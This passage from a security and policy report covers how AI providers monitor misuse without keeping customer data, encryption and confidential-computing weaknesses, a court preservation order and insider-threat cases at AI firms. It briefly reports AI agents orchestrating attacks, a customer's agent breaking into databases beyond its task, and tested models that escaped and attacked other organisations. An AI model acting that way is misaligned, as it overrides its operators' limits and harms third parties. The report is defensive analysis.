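|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule (June) | Anthropic, or the cloud company that sold the access | The same company, unless the customer adds its own key | Approved reviewers can read flagged content | Anthropic's reviewers, on its own platform |
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage (August) | Customer | Not specified | Category and severity | Customer; OpenAI decides whether to act against the account |
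| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage (in development in August) | OpenAI | Customer | Category and severity | Customer; OpenAI decides whether to act against the account |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (September) | Customer, if it chooses | Customer, if it chooses | No content under fully automated review; the customer reports back | Customer |

In Anthropic's system, customers choose separately whether to use customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A bank that moves its data into its own cloud account but never turns on fully automated review may not have shut out Anthropic's reviewers.

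While customers waited, Anthropic let eligible ones use Fable 5 and its successors with ZDR for their own internal applications, though it says it may modify or withdraw this arrangement. Anthropic had called retention essential only weeks earlier. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic considers those customers unlikely to attack anyone, but the exception means that the need for retention depends partly on who the customer is.

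### What had shipped by December

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards became available to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). It worked on Anthropic's own platform, the version of that platform sold through Amazon, and Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. On Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data within its systems.

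When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team collects from the customer's own storage or through an API. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team can send it to the software that handles its other security alerts without spreading conversation text around the company. The team then looks up the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

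Customers give up some features under this arrangement. Anthropic's batch service doesn't accept new jobs. With Anthropic's most capable models, customers that hold their own key also can't use structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed data format. The cloud company charges for storing and moving the data, but most firms will spend more on staff to work through the alerts.

OpenAI had planned to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. As of early December there was no clear public sign of either, although OpenAI may have shared the paper with customers privately. Outsiders therefore had little information beyond the August announcement, which doesn't explain how the software gets access to content that staff cannot open.

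*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's software can still read content hidden from its employees, because it has to decrypt text to scan it. The provider also writes that software. The article quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". At the time of the announcements, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design.

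The dishonest engineer could no longer open last week's contract in a review tool, but might be able to alter the scanning software so that it copied the contract elsewhere. An outside attacker could use the same weakness. With 30 million requests split among a thousand customers' accounts, a thief can't get them all by breaking into one store. But the separation would help much less if the thief took over a scanner with access to all thousand accounts. How much less depends on details the companies haven't published, such as whether a customer can limit where the scanner sends data.

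### Whether catching misuse requires keeping content

The argument for Anthropic's original rule has four steps:

1. Some serious misuse is visible only across several sessions.
2. So someone has to keep the content for a while.
3. So the provider has to keep it.
4. So the provider's staff have to be able to read it.

OpenAI and Anthropic now agree that misuse can be spread across sessions and that someone has to keep the content. Their new designs don't require the provider to hold that content or its staff to be able to read it.

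The evidence for cross-session misuse is fairly good. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question alone could come from a student. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's September threat report documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Both companies benefit from making their monitoring look necessary, but they described the problem in the same way even though they were competing for the same customers.

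Some of these cases can be detected without stored text. To catch best-of-N jailbreaking, a provider could count how many requests from one account its classifiers had blocked in the past hour. Metadata might also expose someone using a stolen API key, through requests made at odd hours, from a new country or at ten times the usual volume. Houze's example is harder because neither question would trigger an alarm, so the software has to keep a record of what the person asked about. It could store a short label instead of the conversation, but a label like "asked about a weakness in Acme's payroll system" discloses much of what the customer wrote.

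Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the research firm Greyhound Research, said in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, and that the companies disagree about how much raw content they need in addition to the signals they keep. Raw content lets investigators search old conversations for a newly discovered method of attack, whereas labels cover only what someone thought to look for in advance.

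The 30-day period has weaker support. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" but didn't explain why that should be 30 days. It also notes that Anthropic didn't disclose how many days of activity its new monitoring covers. An attacker who spread the steps of an attack over a longer period than the window could escape notice. A longer window catches more of these attackers, but Anthropic has to keep another million requests for each extra day. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how many of its confirmed cases a seven-day window would have missed.

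The provider doesn't have to store the content itself, as long as its software can read it wherever it is. The main drawback of storing it with customers is that activity is harder to compare across them. If an attacker steals API keys from five companies and does a fifth of the work through each, each company's storage holds only a fifth of the evidence. Both providers want to detect activity coordinated across accounts, but they haven't explained whether their software can combine evidence from separate customers' storage. If it can, they need to ensure that an alert to one company doesn't reveal what another has been doing.

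When the customer is honest, the weakest step in the argument is the claim that the provider's own staff must read flagged content. Someone has to clear up false alarms, but a bank's security team can do that and already has permission to see confidential deals. Many of the customers Anthropic consulted accepted human review and objected only to who would do it, because rules restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

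### When the customer is the abuser

Both new systems work best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a hospital's stolen API key to write malware, the alert goes to the hospital's security team, which can see at once that none of its staff wrote those prompts and can cancel the key. The team has a strong reason to act, and nobody at the provider has to read patients' records. Much the same applies when a customer's own AI agent starts breaking into databases it was never asked to touch.

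Now suppose the customer is a small "security testing" company set up by a criminal group. An alert about a cyberattack would go to the attackers, who would learn that they have been noticed and perhaps which of their methods to change. They could also tell the provider that they were testing a client's defences with permission. An honest testing company would say the same, and its prompts might look almost identical to the attackers'.

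The provider can still close the account. OpenAI decides whether to act based on an alert's category and severity, and doesn't need the customer's agreement. But its staff can't read the conversations, so they can't identify and warn the victim, give the police the evidence, or study the attack to improve their classifiers. If the group appeals, it chooses which conversations to share. The same problem would arise if a company secretly trained its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation.

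A customer that controls the storage might also delete the evidence. A provider could detect this by keeping a hash of each stored request. Staff couldn't read the request from the hash, but software could use it to check whether the request had later disappeared or changed. For encrypted content, the provider would also need a rule that a customer who withdraws the key during an investigation loses access to the model.

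The simplest protection is to choose customers carefully. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their new systems to eligible organisations, and a bank with a large compliance department is much less likely to be a front for criminals than a company registered last month. Careful selection won't stop a corrupt member of the bank's own security team from dismissing an alert about a friend, so the bank should have a second person check serious cases. The new designs seem clearly better than storage by the provider for well-known customers with sensitive data, but there is still a strong case for letting a few reviewers read flagged content when unknown customers use the most capable models.

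### Keys that the customer holds

A customer-managed key is an encryption key that the customer controls and can revoke. It normally sits in a key service in the customer's own cloud account, and the provider has permission to use it. In the usual arrangement, storing and reading the merger contract works like this:

1. The provider's software creates a fresh key and encrypts the contract with it.
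2. The key service encrypts that fresh key with the customer's key.
3. The provider stores the encrypted contract and the encrypted fresh key together.
4. To read the contract later, the provider's software asks the key service to decrypt the fresh key, then uses it to decrypt the contract.

If the law firm revokes the provider's permission, the key service rejects the next request. The provider still has the encrypted contract but can't read it once any copies of the fresh key are gone from memory. Old backups that contain only encrypted data also become unreadable, without anyone having to find them all. A thief who stole the encrypted files would also need access to the key to read them.

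The customer's key does much less to protect the contract while it is in use. As long as the provider's software has permission to use the key, it can decrypt the contract, and the dishonest engineer might be able to make it do so. The model also needs readable text, whoever holds the key. Revoking the key doesn't protect a readable copy that someone has already made.

If a safety review confirms severely harmful content that an investigation needs, Anthropic may re-encrypt that content with a key the customer doesn't control and keep it past the normal deletion date. The customer's other stored content stays under the customer's own key, and the customer gets a record of each item Anthropic preserves.

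Without this exception, someone who used the model to plan a bombing could destroy the evidence by revoking the key. But the exception also makes revocation less effective. If Anthropic preserves one of the law firm's messages on Monday and the firm revokes its key on Tuesday, Anthropic can still read that message on Wednesday. The firm can complain once it finds out, but it can't undo what happened.

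OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether its storage option would have a similar exception. If it did, OpenAI's claim that its staff have no copy of the customer's keys would be weaker. A customer considering either company's system should ask when content can lose the protection of its key, and who decides.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing aims to protect data while a program is using it. A processor with this feature encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory and decrypts the data only inside the chip. The people who run the server, including anyone who controls its operating system or hypervisor, see only encrypted memory.

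Remote attestation is meant to let the customer check what software is running inside the protected machine. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that ultimately depends on a secret built into the chip. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version it trusts. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the customer's computer sends its data encrypted so that only the protected machine can read it.

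WhatsApp, the messaging app owned by Meta, uses both techniques for Private Processing, which it introduced in 2025 to let an AI model summarise people's unread messages without letting Meta read them. It runs on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips with confidential computing features. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone contacts the service through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta.
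2. The protected machine sends its signed hash.
3. The phone checks that the hash appears in a public list of approved software, which an outside company maintains.
4. The phone encrypts the messages for that machine and sends them.
5. The model writes the summary, and the machine returns it without keeping the messages.

If a dishonest Meta engineer installed a version of the software that copied messages, it would have a different hash. Phones would not connect to it unless Meta also published that hash in the list, where researchers might notice it. The relay also makes it hard to pick out a particular person's messages.

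Researchers have broken the security of the kinds of chips this protection depends on. BadRAM, published in December 2024, used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size, which defeated attestation on AMD processors. AMD issued a fix, but in October 2025 some of the same researchers published Battering RAM, which got around it with a $50 device placed between the processor and an older type of memory.

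TEE.fail, published the same month, worked on newer memory and cost less than $1,000. The chips always encrypted the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the researchers could work out secret keys from patterns in the encrypted traffic. On Intel processors, they recovered the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the researchers showed that this could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's graphics chips. On AMD processors, they extracted a secret key from a program inside a protected machine.

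These attacks were carried out in laboratories on the same families of technology that WhatsApp uses, not on WhatsApp itself. They all require someone to handle the hardware, and AMD and Intel consider physical attacks like the last two beyond what these features are designed to stop. Confidential computing is still a serious obstacle for an engineer or hacker working remotely. It is a weaker barrier against a technician who has access to the server room and is paid by a government that can afford far more than $1,000, so providers that use it still need guards, cameras and locked cabinets.

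Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one mentions remote attestation, but it could fill a large gap in both systems. Suppose a provider's alerts can have 20 categories and four levels of severity. With only 80 possible alerts, each one can carry little more than six bits of information, far too little to leak a contract. But if someone secretly changed the scanning software to raise a particular alert whenever a law firm mentioned a particular company, one alert would be enough to reveal a planned merger. With remote attestation, the firm could check that the scanner was running the published version of the software before letting it read anything.

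Someone would still have to inspect the published version and every update to it. Tetali, who leads a privacy infrastructure team at OpenAI, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. For example, an urgent fix to a classifier might have to wait for customers to approve its hash while attackers kept exploiting the flaw.

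### The court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

A court can forbid a provider from deleting content it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around their paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats.

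The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers. It applied even to chats that users had deleted and to data that privacy law or a contract would normally have required OpenAI to delete. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or API customers with ZDR, whose content OpenAI had not kept. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, but a district judge upheld it in June.

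OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement with the publishers that the court approved in October. The company still had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue preserving new ones from certain accounts the publishers had identified. A user who deleted a chat in June 2025, expecting it to be erased within 30 days, could not be sure it was gone by the end of the year.

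The order was in force for 136 days. In that time, a service that received a million requests a day and normally deleted them after 30 days would have gone from 30 million stored requests to 166 million. OpenAI said it stored the preserved data separately and let only a small legal and security team use it, but a thief could not have stolen that data if OpenAI had deleted it on schedule.

Stored chats can also go to the opposing party in a lawsuit. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and give it to the publishers. The district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. The conversations came from OpenAI's ordinary records for 2022 to 2024, so most of the users had probably never asked OpenAI to delete them.

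Providers' terms usually allow for such orders, so OpenAI did not break its deletion promise by obeying one. But a court or regulator can override a promise to delete data in 30 days, and a customer may have no say in a lawsuit between other parties. ZDR protected customers much better in this case because there was no archive to preserve.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would make some customers' legal position less certain. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has addressed whether a plaintiff suing the AI company could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers. American courts can demand documents that a company controls, even if it doesn't hold them, and a plaintiff might argue that a provider whose software can read the logs controls them. The customer can also be sued directly. A bank that used to have ZDR and kept no logs of its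 own would now have 30 days of its employees' conversations with the model in its cloud account, and its opponents in court could ask for them.

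## Employees, contractors and applicants who act for someone else

Encryption and zero data retention can stop an engineer from opening a customer's contract, but the engineer still has a badge, a company laptop and colleagues who answer questions. Some insiders misuse this access through carelessness, for instance by lending someone a badge. Others steal for money, for a rival or for a company of their own. A state can recruit an employee with gifts, or coerce one by threatening relatives back home. Some applicants lie about who they are to get hired.

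A company often can't tell which kind of insider it has until long after the damage is done, and sometimes it never finds out. In several of the best-documented cases, the evidence of what someone did is much stronger than the evidence of whom they did it for.

### Twitter employees and Saudi Arabia

The Twitter case is the closest precedent for a theft of customer content from an AI company. U.S. prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and an intermediary, Ahmed Almutairi, of passing users' private information to Saudi officials (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*). According to Axios' *Former Twitter employees charged with spying on behalf of Saudi Arabia* (2019), federal prosecutors had never before publicly accused Saudi Arabia of running agents in the United States.

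Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. In 2014 and 2015 he looked up the private details of accounts that criticised the Saudi royal family, and an official close to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, gave him a luxury watch and at least $200,000. Alzabarah, an engineer who kept the site running, took much more data. Prosecutors alleged that he accessed the data of more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015, including email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can reveal roughly where someone is. Neither man's job required him to see users' private information.

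Alzabarah accessed six thousand accounts in six months, or about 33 a day, which should have stood out for an engineer with no reason to access any. Yet Twitter reportedly learned of the problem from Western intelligence officials, who warned it late in 2015 that he was growing close to the Saudi government. Managers confronted him that December, took his laptop and had him escorted out of the building. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial. Twitter then warned a few dozen users that a government might have targeted them.

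Abouammo stayed in the United States. A jury convicted him in August 2022 on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent and money laundering, and acquitted him on five others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court later upheld the verdict but ordered a new sentencing. His challenge to one count, which concerned a false document he gave the FBI, went to the Supreme Court.

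A court has found that a state bought private user data from a technology company's employee. The data was mostly contact details, but it could still do serious harm. The family of Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker whom a Saudi court sentenced to 20 years over an anonymous satirical account, believes the leak exposed him. An AI company also holds what users typed, so a similar agent there could learn both who a dissident is and what they plan to do.

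### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where it trains AI models. From May 2022 he copied more than 1,000 files, over 2,000 pages, to his personal Google Cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and the network cards that connect them. The charges against him concerned these trade secrets, not model weights or customer content.

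Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. This kept Google's monitoring software from recognising the originals. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, which he presented to investors in Beijing in November 2023.

Google first noticed a later upload, which Ding made from China on December 2, 2023. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google learned of the Beijing presentation only on December 29, three days after he resigned. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the door so that he seemed to be in the office while he was in China.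 The colleague may have thought this was a harmless favour.

The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15 years in prison, and seven of trade secret theft, each carrying up to 10.

To convict Ding of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls. Prosecutors showed that he had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government and planned to help build computing systems for state-controlled organisations. They didn't have to prove that the Chinese state recruited him or told him what to take. Ding therefore fits two categories, because he stole for his own company and expected a state to gain from it.

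### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), the recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $13.99. OpenAI's security team couldn't read its encrypted memory card, so it isn't publicly known what the device recorded, if anything.

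On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, and no court has convicted him.

It isn't clear from reports of the criminal complaint why anyone looked behind the television. The room had no camera, but according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then added a camera, which allegedly filmed him entering the room on October 5 and checking behind the television. That day, security staff searched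 a bag he had left in a printer room and removed a second encrypted recorder. When he collected the bag, he allegedly reported a credit card, about $500 and two earphones missing, but not the recorder.

Prosecutors also rely on computer records. Someone used Alfozan's wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a continuous recorder, listen live and encrypt the card. He allegedly used an internal OpenAI tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars, and find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and might meet its ministers.

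OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement reflects what the company had found by mid-October and does not prove that nothing was taken. The recorder could also have captured information that wasn't in any file, since executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, products and dealings with governments.

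The complaint, as reported, names no state and gives no purpose for the recordings. The Saudi connection comes mostly from the argument over bail. Prosecutors said Alfozan had exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him for an AI project there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), the royal wrote in May, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" and Alfozan replied "100". The Saudi consulate offered to help pay his bail. Prosecutors also said he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12 and that the Saudi government had booked the flights.

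On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. On November 24, Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had pointed out that prosecutors had no new evidence of trade secret theft or work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

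The next day the government asked the court to revoke his release, and a judge was due to hear the request on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His lawyer said he had complied with every condition of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). As of December 5, there was no clear public report of the outcome.

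The allegations, if true, show that Alfozan planted a recorder, but not who would have listened to the recordings. A state or an investor might have wanted them, and his LinkedIn profile listed him as a part-time partner at a Saudi venture capital firm. A state link is plausible but unproven. His contacts with officials show that a state was interested in him and was willing to help him after his arrest, but a government also has ordinary reasons to recruit an AI engineer from its own country and to help a citizen in jail.

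### Contractors with a key they shouldn't have had

In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that contractors were using its models without permission. A few people at data-labelling companies, whose workers rate and correct a model's answers for use in training, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. Access remained open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

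Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors had used the models without permission, but Anthropic reported that they had not taken weights, reached customer data or broken into its core networks. No criminal charges or links to a state have come to light. The fast response is reassuring, but Anthropic learned of the problem only because someone told it.

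Anthropic's screening of people with access to its human feedback platforms was weak. About 50,000 people had this access, and outside vendors vetted them. Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the would-be weapon makers it worries about, and that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job testing its models. If one in 10,000 of those with access had wanted to misuse it, that would have been five people.

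### Applicants under false identities

Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

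Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But "have been" is a claim about the past, and a false one could get Anthropic into trouble with the SEC. The quoted statement includes no numbers and doesn't establish that Anthropic hired any of these people, that they took anything or that a state sent them.

North Korea has done this to many other American companies. An applicant uses a stolen American identity, and sometimes an altered photo or a stand-in for the video interview. The employer ships a laptop to an American address, where an accomplice keeps it running alongside dozens of others so the worker can control it from abroad. Most of these workers want the salary, which goes largely to the North Korean state, but some have also stolen data and demanded money for it. AI has made the deception easier. Anthropic (2025)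 found fraudsters using AI to create false identities, and described North Korean workers who relied on its model to pass coding tests and do the job.

A background check can miss an applicant who uses a stolen identity, because the identity belongs to a real person with a clean record. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check under a stolen identity. His new laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. The company's monitoring caught this, and he got no data. An AI company might not catch someone who did good work for a year before copying anything.

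### What would have stopped them

Vetting means checking an applicant's identity, work history and interests before granting access. Anthropic warns applicants and staff in its privacy notice that it may be unable to employ someone who withholds information it needs. The most useful check against a false identity, and one of the cheapest, is to have every new employee collect their laptop in person, so the company can check that their face and documents match those from the interview.

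Vetting is much less effective against people who use their own names. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that Alfozan had worked at Meta before OpenAI, so a check of his career might have found nothing alarming. Ding worked at Google for about three years before he started copying files. Employees can also become a risk after they are hired, if they run up debts, fall out with a manager or get a phone call from an official in the country where their parents live. Companies should therefore repeat the checks for the most sensitive jobs and ask those employees to report outside work, as Ding should have done.

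Compartments give each employee access only to the projects they work on, so someone who bribes an employee gets less. They also slow down work, because engineers often fix problems by reading each other's code, and AI coding agents work better when they can see all of it. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that a company that keeps its code in one shared repository gets this convenience but doesn't isolate its projects. The AI agents and internal search tools that employees use need the same limits, or employees will be able to get around the compartments by asking a chatbot.

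Restricted rooms limit who can hear confidential conversations. According to Constantin's summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, OpenAI now has "tented spaces" and turnstiles in parts of its offices, and keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. A locked door would have been the best defence against the recorder, because Alfozan allegedly reached the room without permission. But a locked door wouldn't stop an executive's assistant from planting one, so the company also has to search the room regularly and keep personal electronics out.

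Behaviour monitoring looks for actions that don't fit a person's job, but it is hard to tune well. Ding copied around three files a day, too few to trigger an alarm for bulk downloads, and lowering the threshold to three would flag half the engineering staff. A rule about where data can go works better. Few employees need to send work files to a personal cloud account, so a company can block nearly all such uploads and investigate the attempts. At Twitter, the useful signal was an engineer opening users' private details without a support case to explain it. Detecting that requires access logs and someone to read them.

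When someone resigns, the company should do an exit check, which means reviewing what they have recently copied, withdrawing their access and recovering their devices. A review of Ding's last 30 days would have missed his big uploads, which had ended seven months before he resigned, so the review needs to go back further than that. Google could also have searched his full history in early December, when it caught him uploading files, instead of accepting his signed statement. That search could have helped convict him, but it couldn't have got the secrets back, because the files had already been in his personal account for months.

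Counter-intelligence means finding out who is trying to recruit a company's staff and investigating suspects without warning them. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to the *Financial Times*. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council. The measures reported at Meta concern its building rather than its hiring.

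The recorder case suggests why such experience is useful. Twitter confronted Alzabarah, and he left the country the next day. OpenAI instead added a camera, gradually withdrew Alfozan's access and called the FBI, which arrested him three days before his flight. OpenAI's approach meant the suspect could be prosecuted, though the companies' situations differed and it isn't known how much the former FBI and CIA officers contributed.

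| Case | Defence most likely to have stopped it | How an insider might still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Access to private details only for staff with a case to work on | Bribe someone whose job includes such cases |
| Ding | Blocking uploads to personal accounts | Photograph the screen |
| OpenAI recorder | Locked room, regular searches, no personal electronics | Recruit someone who attends the meetings |
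| Anthropic contractors | Keys that work only for the assigned task and model, and expire quickly | Misuse the model within the assigned task |
| False identities | Meeting the new employee in person before granting access | Send a real person under their real name |

Every defence in the table forces an insider either to recruit someone with more access or to steal less. For model weights, a company can go further and require two people to approve any copy.

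### The warnings at OpenAI

In early November 2026 many outlets reported that OpenAI had neglected its employees' warnings about espionage. Those reports are based on a Reuters investigation of November 3, which AsiaOne republished as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Retellings such as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) therefore don't add independent evidence.

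Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff began raising security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and took them to top executives and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The employees argued that foreign governments could get at the company's technology with relative ease. Most of OpenAI's code was in one repository, so anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

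OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". The company added that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository contains neither the weights nor all of its code. Reuters also reported, citing one source, that an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

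The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggested. One of the five sources agreed with OpenAI that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, and OpenAI presumably moved a quarter of those engineers to security because it saw a need. The sources are anonymous, but a former researcher, Will DePue, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Nobody in the reporting, however, identified a state that had exploited these weaknesses.

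The recorder doesn't prove the warnings right either. They were mainly about how much an employee could read on a computer, whereas someone who bugs an executive meeting room presumably wants information they can't get from a computer. A separate *New York Times* investigation, which appeared in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), is easy to confuse with the Reuters one. It involved two employees who had warned about the security of tests on AI models, and those models later escaped and attacked other organisations.

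### Suspicion of foreign staff

Two days after the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, the conservative website Hot Air ran Sexton's column *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (2026). Other people have asked the same question more quietly. Nationality has some bearing on the risk. Ding is a Chinese national and Alzabarah is a Saudi citizen, and a government can most easily threaten people who have family within its reach.

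Nationality is still a poor way to choose whom to distrust. Suppose an AI company employs 2,000 foreign nationals, three of whom are spies. If it treated all 2,000 as suspects, it would be wrong about 1,997 of them. It would also overlook people like Abouammo, who was a US citizen, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. A foreign intelligence service that knew the rule would recruit Americans instead.

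The rule would also deprive the company of talent. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022 slightly more of the top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Many of these researchers could work elsewhere, including for the governments that the company fears. The Justice Department's China Initiative ran from 2018 to 2022. Several of its cases against scientists collapsed, and many researchers of Chinese descent said it made them afraid to work in the United States. US law also generally bans hiring discrimination by national origin, with narrow exceptions for national security.

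A fairer approach is to match the checks to the access each job gives. Everyone who can copy weights or read customer content would answer the same questions about outside employers, debts, and relatives who could be threatened. Some of these questions will affect immigrants more than other people, so the company should use the answers mainly to protect people. If the secret police visit an engineer's brother, she needs to be able to tell the security team without losing her job. If she expects to be fired, she will keep quiet, and the people threatening her brother will have more power over her.

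### Monitoring and whistleblowers

Tools that catch a spy can also identify an employee who talks to a regulator or a reporter. Monitoring software may mistake someone who collects documents to show the authorities that a company is lying about safety for a thief. The five people who spoke to Reuters described security weaknesses that the public had reason to know about. If they had believed that OpenAI could see every message and document they opened, some might have stayed silent.

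The fear has some basis. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, says the company gave him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak protection against foreign spies, and later cited the memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his departure. Whichever account is right, other employees heard about the dispute and could conclude that raising security concerns is risky.

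The best reply is to monitor some things more strictly than others. Whistleblowers almost never need a copy of the model weights or thousands of customers' conversations, so strict monitoring of those does them little harm. Reading employees' private messages harms whistleblowers much more, and it probably would have added little in the cases above, because Ding's uploads, Alzabarah's searches and the contractors' use of the key all left traces in company systems.

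Companies should also keep the team that investigates spying from looking for people who talk to the press. Investigators should have to give a reason and get a second person's approval before opening a colleague's messages, much as a reviewer should before reading a customer's chat. Insider-risk staff are insiders too, and a state would have good reason to recruit them.

The law gives whistleblowers some protection. California's SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, and forbids them to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. Neither law clearly covers an engineer who tells a newspaper that too many colleagues can read the company's code. Until one does, the companies that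 watch their staff most closely will depend on their executives to listen when someone reports a weakness. Reuters' sources doubted that OpenAI's executives listened.

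## Evidence of state-backed attacks on AI companies

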